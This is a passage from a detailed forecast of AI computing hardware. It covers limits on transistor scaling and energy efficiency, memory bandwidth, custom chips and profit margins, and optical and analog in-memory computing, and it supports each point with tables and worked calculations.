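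Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's model doesn't include 3D stacking, an omission they list as a limitation, and it has no separate term for chip size. They give three reasons for leaving out size: the number of cores already reflects it, larger GPUs don't improve price-performance, and ten times the area would raise speed only about threefold, by a rule of thumb that performance grows with the square root of a processor's complexity. The second reason is sound, but the third seems inconsistent with their own equation, in which ten times as many cores make a GPU about eight times as fast, and with Blackwell, whose second die nearly doubled its speed.

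Even so, transistors may not keep shrinking for long. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu conclude that GPU progress will become much harder around the mid-2030s, and TSMC's density figures suggest that the slowdown has already begun. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's work is better evidence that progress will slow than that it will stop by a particular date.

### The energy limit

Ho and colleagues looked for a limit on energy efficiency, which doesn't depend on the names of process nodes. They asked how many operations a chip could ever do per joule if it still used digital CMOS circuits. Almost all the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

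**energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)**

They considered 4-bit operations, which use the least energy, and gave each quantity a range of values that an ideal future chip might reach.

| Quantity | Range for an ideal chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Thermodynamic minimum, plus a margin for reliability |
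| Switches, and wires, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | From a bare 4-bit multiplier to one with control circuitry |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | Today's chips are at the top of the range |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About 240 today |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

Landauer's principle sets the thermodynamic minimum, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for each bit erased at room temperature. A transistor working near this minimum would make constant errors, so the range starts about ten times higher.

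Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues divided this by 16 to compare it with the H100, assuming, like Dally, that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. This gives a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for the remaining gain runs from about 15-fold to 2,900-fold. Energy efficiency has been growing by 30–40% a year. At that rate, starting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit between 2038 and 2042, but the low end of the interval between 2030 and 2032.

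Engineers may never get near the central estimate, because much of the gain depends on shorter wires and lower voltage. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut wire energy 49-fold, but leakage has prevented large voltage reductions since about 2005. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, gate spacing falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and voltage only to 0.6 volts. If wire length follows gate spacing, these two changes would cut the energy needed to charge each wire by a factor of only 1.7. Any further gain would have to come from chip designs that use fewer wires and switches for each operation.

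The estimate also mostly leaves out memory. Reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a single 4-bit number would use as much energy as roughly 94,000 operations at the central limit. A chip could approach that limit only if it reused each number a great many times or if memory also became far more efficient.

A limit on energy efficiency affects a forecast based on electricity supply sooner than one based on money. By Ho and colleagues' figures, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Electricity would make up half the combined cost only if the price of computing hardware fell to a tenth while energy efficiency stayed the same.

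### Why arithmetic outruns memory

Arithmetic circuits fill the area of a chip, but the connections to memory run mainly along its edges. If a square chip doubles in width, its area quadruples while its perimeter only doubles. Data also has to travel along wires much longer than those inside a multiplier, and Ho and colleagues found no improvement in the capacitance of on-chip wires between 2007 and 2022. At 5 picojoules a bit, reading 8 terabytes a second takes 320 watts, nearly a quarter of Blackwell Ultra's 1,400 watts.

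Nvidia's specifications for the V100 and Blackwell Ultra show the effect on bandwidth:

| | V100 (2017) | Blackwell Ultra (2025) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed in matrix units | 120 trillion FLOP/s | 2,500 trillion FLOP/s | 45% |
| Memory size | 16 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 42% |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.9 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second | 31% |

Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 accelerators found that both memory measures grew more slowly, each doubling about every four years (19% a year). Nvidia's leading chips have done better, partly because each one carries more stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The extra stacks add to the cost, and Sims reports in *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* that memory makers have raised their prices fivefold since 2025.

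To see when a chip has to wait for data, suppose a Blackwell Ultra multiplies inputs by a grid of 16,384 by 16,384 stored 8-bit numbers. The grid takes up 268 megabytes, so reading it at 8 terabytes a second takes 34 microseconds, however many tokens the chip processes at once. Each token needs two operations per stored number, and the chip's peak speed is 5,000 trillion FLOP/s.

| Tokens processed together | Time to read the grid | Time for the arithmetic | Share of peak speed |
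|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 34 microseconds | 3.4 microseconds | 10% |
| 313 | 34 microseconds | 34 microseconds | Up to 100% |
| 4,096 | 34 microseconds | 440 microseconds | Up to 100% |

A chip now has to process about 313 tokens together to keep its matrix units busy, more than twice the roughly 133 needed on the V100. Training easily exceeds that number. With only 32 tokens, the matrix units are idle 90% of the time, and making them faster would barely help.

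The data-heavy operations that took 39% of a transformer layer's time on older Nvidia chips speed up only as fast as bandwidth does. If arithmetic speed keeps growing by 45% a year and bandwidth by 31%, after four years matrix multiplication will be 4.4 times as fast and the data-heavy operations 2.9 times as fast. The whole layer will be 3.7 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.61 ÷ 4.4 + 0.39 ÷ 2.9)), so utilisation will fall by about a sixth. Software could prevent this by combining several steps so that the data moves only once, which may be why utilisation in well-run training has held up so far.

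Keeping more data on the processor can help only a little. TSMC says on-chip memory in its N2 process stores about 38 megabits per square millimetre, so an 800-square-millimetre die containing nothing else would hold 3.8 gigabytes. Storing a model of a trillion 8-bit parameters would take more than 260 such dies. On-chip memory also shrinks more slowly than logic, which is partly why TSMC's density figures are lower for whole chips than for logic.

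Larger packages won't necessarily close the gap either. TSMC's 14-reticle package will have ten compute dies and about 20 memory stacks, or about two stacks per die, compared with four per die in Blackwell Ultra. Each stack would have to be twice as fast to maintain today's bandwidth per die.

### What to assume for 2027–2030 and after

For 2027 to 2030, a forecaster can reasonably assume that better manufacturing will raise speed in a fixed number format by about 10% a year, both per dollar and per watt. TSMC's claims for A14 work out at 10–13% a year, and Dally's estimate of a threefold gain from manufacturing over 12 years at about 10%. The 10% figure holds for speed per dollar only as long as silicon remains a small part of a chip's price.

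A range of 5–20% a year allows for surprises. Growth could be near the bottom if more processes are delayed, as A16 was, or if buyers are slow to switch to new ones. N2 made up only 8% of TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026, and the company is still building new factories for 3-nanometre chips. The top of the range matches Epoch AI's estimate that raw operations per second have grown by 20% a year in the past.

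There is much less evidence about the period after 2030. High-NA lithography, larger masks and stacked transistors could sustain roughly the current rate, but the industry roadmap for wire length and voltage implies only about 4% a year. A central rate of 7% a year is a compromise between these two rates.

| Assumption | 2027–2030 | 2031–2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from manufacturing | 10% (5–20%) | 7% (2–15%) |
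| Total gain over the period | 1.5× (1.2–2.1×) | 1.4× (1.1–2.0×) |
| Yearly growth in memory bandwidth per chip | 25% (15–35%) | 20% (10–30%) |

The ranges are rough 90% intervals based on judgement, not a statistical fit. The bandwidth row is for judging utilisation, and multiplying the manufacturing gain by it would overstate the improvement. A cautious forecast would also assume utilisation is a sixth lower by 2030.

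On a logarithmic scale, manufacturing gains of 10% a year provide less than a third of the past 37% annual growth in price-performance. For that trend to continue, chip design, number formats and lower prices would together have to add about 25% a year (1.37 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.25).

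## How much further specialised digital chips can go

Designers have nearly used up the gains from shorter number formats, so these can supply little of the 25% annual improvement needed, on top of better manufacturing, to continue the past trend. The outlook therefore depends largely on whether designers can tailor chips more closely to AI, and on whether custom chips cost companies such as Google less because the designs are better or only because profit margins are lower.

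### What each design leaves out

Designers have already cut most of the energy that GPUs once used to prepare instructions, so the more ambitious specialised designs mainly reduce data movement.

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the least extreme of the specialised chips. Both have large grids of multipliers and rely on software to plan where data will be, so they need less control circuitry than a GPU. The TPU v7 has grids of 256 by 256 multipliers, double the earlier width, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Each input takes part in 256 multiplications instead of 128, so the chip fetches half as many inputs for the same arithmetic. But a matrix only 128 columns wide leaves half the grid idle.

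Cerebras, a US company, makes each processor from a single large square of silicon cut from a wafer, so data can cross the whole processor without leaving the silicon. Manufacturers normally cut a wafer into dozens of dies, which customers then reconnect with much slower links. The third version of the Cerebras processor has an area of 46,225 square millimetres and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would still fill 23 of these wafers, so Cerebras trains large models by keeping the parameters in separate memory and sending them to the wafer one layer at a time.

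Groq's chips keep all their data on the processor and have no hardware for scheduling work. Instead, software sets in advance what every circuit will do in each clock cycle. This design nearly eliminates waiting for memory when a model generates text one token at a time, but it limits how much data each chip can hold. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes, so storing a trillion 8-bit parameters would take over 4,000 of them.

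Two start-ups are specialising chips further. Etched announced a chip in 2024 that runs only transformers, and claimed it was about 20 times as fast as an H100 at inference. Taalas builds one model's parameters into the chip's wiring, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. In February 2026 it showed a chip containing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that generated about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Taalas says it can make chips for a new model in about two months, because only two layers of the wiring change.

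| Design | What it leaves out | Main saving | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU, Trainium | Much of a GPU's control circuitry | Chip area and energy | The largest models |
| Cerebras | Links between separate dies | Time and energy spent moving data | Smaller models |
| Groq | High-bandwidth memory, scheduling hardware | Waiting for memory | Inference only |
| Etched | Support for models other than transformers | Chip area | Inference only |
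| Taalas | The ability to load a different model | Reading parameters | Impossible |

### Why most of these savings don't reach training

Training needs much more memory than inference. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter, including its correction and running averages of past corrections, while inference in 8-bit numbers needs one byte. Training a trillion-parameter model this way takes 16,000 gigabytes, the combined memory of about 70,000 of Groq's first chips, not counting intermediate results. Training also spends less time waiting for memory, so removing that wait speeds it up less. A Taalas chip can't train its model at all, because its parameters are fixed and training changes them at every step.

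Of the specialised chips, only TPUs and Trainium have been used to train models at the largest scale. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. One Amazon site in Indiana had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic by October 2025. Cerebras has also trained complete models, but much smaller ones. The largest in a family it released in 2023 had 13 billion parameters and took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than 1/200,000 of the compute in the earlier example of a $10 billion Rubin cluster.

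Other large companies mostly use their own chips for inference. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips to run models for Facebook and Instagram but trains its leading models on Nvidia GPUs. Microsoft's Maia 200 runs OpenAI models and Microsoft's office assistant.

Nvidia has adopted one of the narrower designs. In December 2025 it licensed Groq's technology, for a reported $20 billion, and hired Groq's founder. The deal is good evidence that chips with only on-chip memory are useful for generating text quickly, because Nvidia paid for the technology despite having the most to lose from it. The technology could help training indirectly, by speeding up the attempts that models generate in reinforcement learning, but it changes little for the rest of training.

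### The custom share of the market

Custom chips already provide a large minority of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips made up about 65% of the capacity sold to date and Google's about 18%. Google also held more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its TPUs.

These cumulative shares change slowly as new chips are sold, and sales of custom chips have been growing faster than sales of other AI chips. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third quarter of 2026, up 221% from a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). That figure includes networking chips, but TPUs account for a large part of it. The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled in a single quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents.

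GPU sales are growing quickly too. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110% year on year to $107.6 billion in the quarter ending October 2026. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion of this in its first quarter on sale, according to Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). At $100,000 per GPU, that is about 200,000 GPUs, or 1.8 million H100-equivalents. One new Nvidia product therefore added nearly as much capacity as all of Broadcom's TPUs, so the sales figures don't show custom chips replacing GPUs.

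### Design costs and a moving target

Designing a chip costs the same whether a company makes a thousand or a million. Thompson and Spanuth (2021) argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that this fixed cost divides computing into two groups. "Fast lane" applications get powerful specialised processors, while "slow lane" applications have to use general-purpose ones that are barely improving. According to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (2019), their model of when specialising is worthwhile has four inputs: the design cost, the number of chips, the speedup, and how fast general-purpose processors improve.

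A simplified version leaves out the last of these:

**break-even volume = design cost ÷ saving per chip**

Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a TPU v7, while Nvidia's GB200 costs about $37,000. The TPU has 92% of the GB200's peak 8-bit speed, so each one replaces about $34,000 of Nvidia hardware and saves Google about $22,000. If the design and its software cost $1 billion (an assumed figure), Google breaks even after about 45,000 chips. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Design cost is therefore no obstacle for a company of Google's size, but a developer that needs 10,000 chips would lose hundreds of millions of dollars by designing its own.

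The fourth input is a bigger problem for new designs. Thompson and Spanuth found that supercomputers with specialised processors, mostly GPUs, improved their calculations per watt almost five times as fast as those without. That supports specialisation in general, but AI developers moved away from CPUs years ago, so a new AI chip has to compete with GPUs. GPU price-performance grows by about 37% a year, which means it doubles in 2.2 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.37), about as long as a new chip takes to design and build. A start-up whose design has twice the price-performance of today's GPUs may therefore have no lead left when the chip ships.

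### If models change before the chip arrives

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her argument is usually read as a warning to chip designers that a chip fitted to today's models may be useless for tomorrow's. It also explains why specialising chips has been fairly safe so far. Researchers with chips that excel at matrix multiplication tend to develop methods based on it, and ideas that need something else run slowly and attract less work. Chips for matrix multiplication in general are therefore much less likely to become obsolete than chips for one type of model.

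Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, turns the case against narrow chips into a formula. A designer can give a share *x* of the chip to specialised circuits and the rest to programmable ones. *S* is the share of the work in which more computation still improves the results. Lu assumes that this work has to stay on the programmable circuits, because developers keep changing how they do it. The specialised circuits do the remaining work *R* times as efficiently. The running time, relative to a fully programmable chip, is:

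**T = (1 − S) ÷ (1 + (R − 1)x) + S ÷ (1 − x)**

Specialised circuits reduce the first term but increase the second, because they take space from the programmable circuits. They reduce the total only if R is greater than 1 ÷ (1 − S). The table applies the formula to circuits that are ten times as efficient, using the best *x* in each row.

| Share of work that must stay programmable (S) | Efficiency needed to justify any specialised circuits | Best share of the chip to specialise, if R = 10 | Speedup |
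|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 33% | 2.0× |
| 50% | 2× | 17% | 1.25× |
| 80% | 5× | 5% | 1.02× |
| 90% | 10× | 0% | None |

Even a tenfold advantage is worth very little once most of the work keeps changing. But this result assumes that specialised circuits can't do any of the changing work, which is false of matrix units. Matrix multiplication is both the most specialised thing an AI chip does and the part that developers most want to scale up. Lu avoids this problem by treating the TPU as a broad design that speeds up matrix arithmetic in general. Lu's model is better read as an argument against chips like Etched's. It is a weaker argument against fixed-model chips for a company that plans to run the same AI model unchanged for years.

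There is also no measured value of *S* for AI training, so we can't use the formula to work out where specialisation should stop. Recent projects give better evidence of the risk. Microsoft's first Maia chip was reportedly designed more for image processing than for generative AI, and never ran AI services at scale. Its successor was about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for design changes. Tesla closed its Dojo project in 2025 after years of work on a training chip.

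Software also favours GPUs. Developers have written AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, since before the current AI boom, and a new chip needs its own versions of the tools and of the small programs that do the arithmetic. Poor software lowers utilisation, but the price difference can be large enough to outweigh this. By Epoch AI's figures, Trainium2 has 4.4 times the H100's speed per dollar in 8-bit arithmetic, and the GB300 has about 1.6 times. If GB300s ran at 40% utilisation, Trainium2 would match their speed per dollar at 14%, counting chip costs alone. Amazon can therefore tolerate quite bad software, though a customer who pays a normal market price can't.

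### Cheaper chip design with AI

Computer scientists have repeatedly found that specialised systems outperform general ones, but they are used only where the gain outweighs the cost of building them. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) makes this point about operating systems, databases and networks as well as hardware, and proposes automating specialisation. Its evidence comes from programs that solve logic problems, a much easier case than chips because software doesn't have to be manufactured.

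The evidence from chip design is limited. Google has used its AlphaChip AI system to arrange blocks of circuitry on several generations of TPU, although other researchers dispute how much better it is than conventional tools. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI coding agent, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. These are improvements to individual steps, and neither shows that a whole chip has become much cheaper to design.

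A large fall in design cost would matter most to smaller buyers. If AI reduced the assumed design cost from $1 billion to $200 million, the break-even volume in the earlier calculation would fall from 45,000 chips to 9,000. The developer that needs 10,000 chips would then need just enough to justify designing its own.

Saving time would help less, because AI design tools don't speed up manufacturing. Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and a year to manufacture, test and install. If GPUs improve by 37% a year, they improve 2.2-fold in that time. Halving the design time cuts the total to 21 months, in which GPUs still improve 1.7-fold. Shorter cycles would also reduce the risk of guessing wrong about future models, and Meta already plans a new MTIA chip roughly every six months. But Nvidia can use the same tools to improve its GPUs faster, which would make them harder to beat. AI design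 tools are a reason to raise the upper end of a forecast, but not yet its central estimate.

### Better chips or cheaper ones

According to Epoch AI's figures, the TPU v6e has 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 (5.9 times that of an H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300). However, the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit, while the price used for the TPU doesn't include Google's.

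Removing that profit takes one division. A gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, and Nvidia's was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Making the product therefore cost about 25.2% of its price:

2.33 ÷ (1 − 0.748) ≈ 9.2

Priced at Nvidia's cost, the GB300 offers 9.2 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its sale price. The TPU offers 5.9 times, so the GB300 now ranks above it rather than below.

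The comparison reverses again if the supplier's margin is also removed from the TPU's price. The price Google pays includes a profit for Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at about 60%. Without that margin, the v6e's figure rises to 5.88 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 14.7. The next table applies both margins to several chips. Trainium2's figure stays almost the same because Amazon designs the chip in-house and its outside partners earn relatively little.

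| Chip | Performance per dollar at the owner's price | At the approximate cost of making it |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | 5.9 | 14.7 |
| TPU v7 | 5.1 | 12.6 |
| Trainium2 | 4.4 | About 4.4 |
| GB300, 4-bit peak | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| GB300, 8-bit peak | 1.6 | 6.2 |

(All figures are multiples of the H100 at its 2025 sale price. The TPU v7 row uses Epoch AI's price of $12,000.)

Trainium2 gives Amazon almost twice as much performance per dollar as the GB300 gives Nvidia's customers at its 4-bit peak. If Nvidia's profit is removed from the GB300's price, Trainium2 gives less than half as much, and the GB300 stays ahead even at its 8-bit peak. By this measure, Trainium2 is cheaper for Amazon but not a better chip, though it is also somewhat older than the GB300.

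The TPUs keep their lead, but including the v6e overstates it for training. Epoch AI classes the v6e as an inference chip, and it has much less memory than the training versions. The fairest comparison is between the v7, which is built for training, and Nvidia's B200, since both have 192 gigabytes of memory.

Nvidia's company-wide margin is also a poor guide to the cost of a single chip, because the company earns less on complete systems. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* adds up the cost of the parts instead. Epoch AI also estimates, by a similar method, that Google's TPU v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500. The B200 on its own peaks at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s and the v7 at 4,614 trillion, so the manufacturing cost per trillion FLOP/s is $1.42 for the B200 and about $1.09 for the v7, a 1.3-fold advantage for the v7. At the prices their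 owners pay, the v7's advantage over the GB200 is about 2.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, lower manufacturing cost explains only a quarter of that advantage, and margins explain the rest.

Even that quarter may not come from specialisation, because TSMC makes the v7 on a 3-nanometre process and the B200 on an older 4-nanometre one. A more specialised processor also can't save much on manufacturing. Logic dies account for less than 15% of the B200's $6,400 manufacturing cost, while high-bandwidth memory accounts for $2,900. A design that did the same arithmetic on half the silicon would reduce the total by about 7%. Google and Amazon have to buy the same kind of memory, and its price is rising.

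Costs beyond the chip narrow the gap further. Google claims that a TPU v7 costs it about 44% less to own and run than one GPU's share of a GB200 server, or 1.6 times as much peak speed per dollar. Much of that advantage also reflects Nvidia's profit. TPUs may achieve higher utilisation, which would add to their advantage. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 90% for TPUs and 70–80% for GPUs on transformers. These figures are far above the 35–50% typical of well-run training, so they probably describe shorter stretches of pure matrix arithmetic.

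Energy efficiency is a second way to compare custom chips with GPUs, and profit margins don't affect it. Maia 200 does about 6.7 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt of its rated power (5,000 trillion ÷ 750), and Meta's MTIA 500, due in 2027, does about 5.9 trillion. Nvidia's Blackwell does 4.2 trillion, while its successor, Rubin, does about 7 trillion even when the watts include the rest of the data centre (17,500 trillion ÷ 2,500). These are peak speeds, and Rubin is newer than Maia. But if custom designs had a large built-in advantage in efficiency, Nvidia's next GPU would not have erased it so quickly. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports Broadcom's chief executive as saying that Google's newest inference chip, the TPU 8i, at least matches Rubin. That is a supplier's claim about its own product, and even if it is right, it implies that the two chips are close.

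### Falling margins as a one-time gain

Buyers benefit equally whether price-performance rises because chips improve or because Nvidia's gross margin falls, but forecasters need to separate the two causes because there is a limit to how far the margin can fall. If manufacturing cost stays the same, lowering the margin from 74.8% to a new level *m* multiplies price-performance by (1 − *m*) ÷ 0.252.

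| New gross margin | Total gain | Yearly gain if spread over four years | Yearly gain after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.5% | 1.13× | 3% | None |
| 60% | 1.6× | 12% | None |
| 50% | 2.0× | 19% | None |
| 0% | 4.0× | 41% | None |

If Nvidia gave up all its profit on each chip, price-performance would rise fourfold, which is less than five years' growth at 37% a year. A fall in its profit margin to 60% by 2030 is more plausible, and would raise price-performance by 12% a year until the margin stopped falling. Extending that trend to 2040 would imply that Nvidia sells its chips for less than they cost to make.

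A developer that switches from GPUs to its own custom chips also gets a one-time gain, because it can stop paying Nvidia's margin only once. Outside customers may not gain as much. If Google sold the v7, which costs it $12,000, at a 50% gross margin, the price would be $24,000. Its performance per dollar would then be 2.5 times an H100's, close to the 2.3 times that the GB300 reaches at its 4-bit peak.

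Lower margins would also weaken the case for custom chips. At a 50% margin, a GB200 would cost about $19,000, and Google's saving on each v7 would shrink from $22,000 to about $5,000. The break-even volume would rise from 45,000 chips to about 190,000.

There is little sign of a price war so far. SemiAnalysis argues that companies benefit from TPUs before they use them, presumably because a credible alternative helps them bargain with Nvidia. But Nvidia's gross margin was higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, when it was 73.4%. The company expects 71–72% for the following quarter, according to Business Today's *Nvidia Q3 earnings*, which attributes the fall to the start of production of new systems. If higher costs are the reason, the lower margin won't make computation cheaper.

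It is reasonable to assume that chip design will add 5% a year to price-performance in a fixed number format from 2027 to 2030, with a range of 0–10%. The bottom of the range reflects recent chips, whose speed has grown almost exactly in line with transistor counts, and the top reflects the informal estimate from the discussion among forecasters. Lower margins and the shift to custom chips might improve price-performance by another factor of 1.2 in total by 2030, or about 5% a year, with a range from no improvement to a factor of 1.6. After 2030, this second gain should be zero unless margins are still high.

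With 10% a year from manufacturing, these assumptions give growth of about 21% a year (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.05). Maintaining the past rate of 37% a year would require a further 13% a year from shorter number formats or a different kind of hardware.

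## What other kinds of computing hardware could add

Hardware that did the same arithmetic in a different, much cheaper way could supply the extra 13% a year needed to keep up the past trend. Researchers are working on chips that calculate with light, memory that does arithmetic, brain-inspired chips, and reversible, thermodynamic and quantum computers. Whether any of these has trained a model matters a great deal for a forecast of training compute, but nearly all the impressive results come from running models already trained on ordinary chips.

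### Computing with light

Light passing through a fixed arrangement of optical parts multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, because each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A digital chip needs about *N*² multiplications for a list of *N* numbers, but an optical chip does them all at once, and only the work of getting numbers in and out grows with *N* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024, *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*).

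Getting numbers in and out takes a lot of energy, though, because the data starts and ends as digital electronics. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes a photonic processor that ran standard networks, including the language model BERT, without modification. It does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. Nvidia's H100 does 1.4 trillion per watt (989 trillion on 700 watts). (A table in *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) lists the processor at 65.5 trillion operations per watt, but the review's text gives the 78 watts.) Temperature changes disturb optical parts, so Lightmatter also had to stabilise each of about a million components individually.

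The largest models to run on optical hardware so far are Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (2026) announced a server that runs them in real time, using light for the heavy matrix multiplication and a digital processor for the rest. Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* gives a target of 100 trillion operations per watt for the next servers, at a precision equivalent to 4-bit or 8-bit integers. That would be about 14 times Rubin's 8-bit efficiency. Neither announcement gives the existing server's speed in tokens per second.

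Neurophos, a start-up in Texas, projects even higher speeds. Jacobs, in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*, reports that its planned chip has a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 optical elements running at 56 GHz and would do 470,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second on 1–2 kilowatts. But one grid should do only about 112,000 trillion (1,000 × 1,000 × 2 × 56 billion), and Jacobs reports one grid per die. Two dies would give 224,000 trillion, close to the 235,000 trillion in DonanımHaber's *Nvidia’ya optik rakip*. Memory is a harder problem, because each grid would take in 28 terabytes of 4-bit inputs a second, 3.5 times the memory bandwidth of a whole Blackwell Ultra. Nearly all of that data would have to come from memory on the chip itself.

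Q.ANT, a German company, is closer to selling products. It announced its first commercial orders in May 2026 and ran an image generator on its photonic processor in June, according to StorageNewsletter's *ISC 2026* (2026). In November it showed a language model that used light for one part of the calculation, a Fourier transform, alongside an AMD GPU. *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026) notes that the announcement did not compare speed or energy use with ordinary hardware. Q.ANT's chief executive concedes that a return on investment from running language models is still hard to achieve, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Remember optical computing*.

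Wang and colleagues also used light to help train a transformer with 1.07 billion parameters, which they believe was by far the largest model trained on unconventional hardware. Normal training passes the error backwards through the network one layer at a time. They instead multiplied the error by a fixed random matrix and sent the result to all the layers at once. Scattering light through a cloudy material did the multiplication with almost no computation, and GPUs did the rest of the work. Training took about 20 hours, compared with 2 hours using the normal method on the same network, and the model could read only 24 tokens at a time. Optical training was faster than the normal method on the largest simple network they timed, which had 96 layers, but only by 2% (13.09 milliseconds per example against 13.39).

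In *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training*, Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim (2025) trained a neural network with backpropagation, the normal method, and did nearly all the calculation on a photonic chip. The network had two inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output, with 24 weights in total. They describe a general photonic processor that could compete with GPUs as "a distant goal".

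Nobody has yet built a practical optical memory, so these machines will keep depending on electronic memory. Lightelligence, another optical chip company, expects machines to combine optical and electronic parts for at least the next few decades (Physics World's *Optical chipmaker focuses on high performance computing*).

Optical links are a different technology and much closer to wide use. They carry data between chips as light but do no arithmetic. Nvidia already uses optical switches in its Rubin platform, according to DonanımHaber, and Oriole Networks says its optical network for AMD chips has moved from concept to deployment (IEEE ComSoc's *Oriole Networks photonic networking platform to be integrated with AMD GPUs/CPUs*). Lightmatter itself now concentrates on links. In a forecast, the benefit of optical links belongs under utilisation and data-centre power, and also including it as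 a new kind of computing would count it twice.

### Arithmetic inside memory

Analog in-memory computing stores each of a network's weights as the conductance of a memory cell, or how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance. By Kirchhoff's law, currents that meet on a shared wire add up. If two cells with conductances of 30 and 50 microsiemens receive 0.2 and 0.1 volts, the wire carries 6 + 5 = 11 microamps, which is the sum of two products. A grid of cells multiplies a whole matrix this way without moving the weights.

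IBM and Micron published the densest example in November 2026. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) bonded a logic chip to flash memory holding 24 million weights. An image-recognition network with 11 million weights scored 95.96% on a standard ten-category test, compared with 96.39% in software. On a harder test with 100 categories, it scored 76.6%, compared with 79.8% in software. The hardware did only the matrix arithmetic, with software handling the rest, and the network was trained elsewhere.

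The chip fits 4.8 million weights on each square millimetre, about twelve times as many as the best earlier analog chip in the paper's comparison. A trillion weights would still need roughly 260 dies of 800 square millimetres. The density could improve a lot, because the flash cells take up only a twentieth of the area and control circuits fill the rest. The chip does up to 4.2 trillion operations per second per watt with weights accurate to three or four bits, while Nvidia's Blackwell matches that efficiency at 8 bits. Blackwell benefits from a newer manufacturing process, but analog designs also have to convert every result back into digital form, and more precise conversion takes more time and energy.

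Training is harder because it changes the weights constantly. Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, needed an average of 11 electrical pulses to set a cell to within 2% of its target, and 89 to get within 0.2%. Their physical array had 32 cells, and they simulated the training results.

*Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) simulated analog training of transformers with up to 123 million parameters, while most earlier studies stopped at a few million. Its method does two of the three large multiplications in training on analog cells and the third, which calculates the corrections to the weights, on digital circuits. The corrections need high precision because they are small differences between large numbers. If one training example pushes a weight up by 10.0 and another pushes it down by 9.9, the true change is 0.1, which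 coarse rounding can easily erase. Analog training improved with model size at almost the same rate as digital training, although its results were worse at every size.

The three multiplications take equal amounts of arithmetic, and one of them stays digital. Even if the analog cells cost nothing, they could cut the total cost of this arithmetic by at most two-thirds.

### Brain-inspired chips

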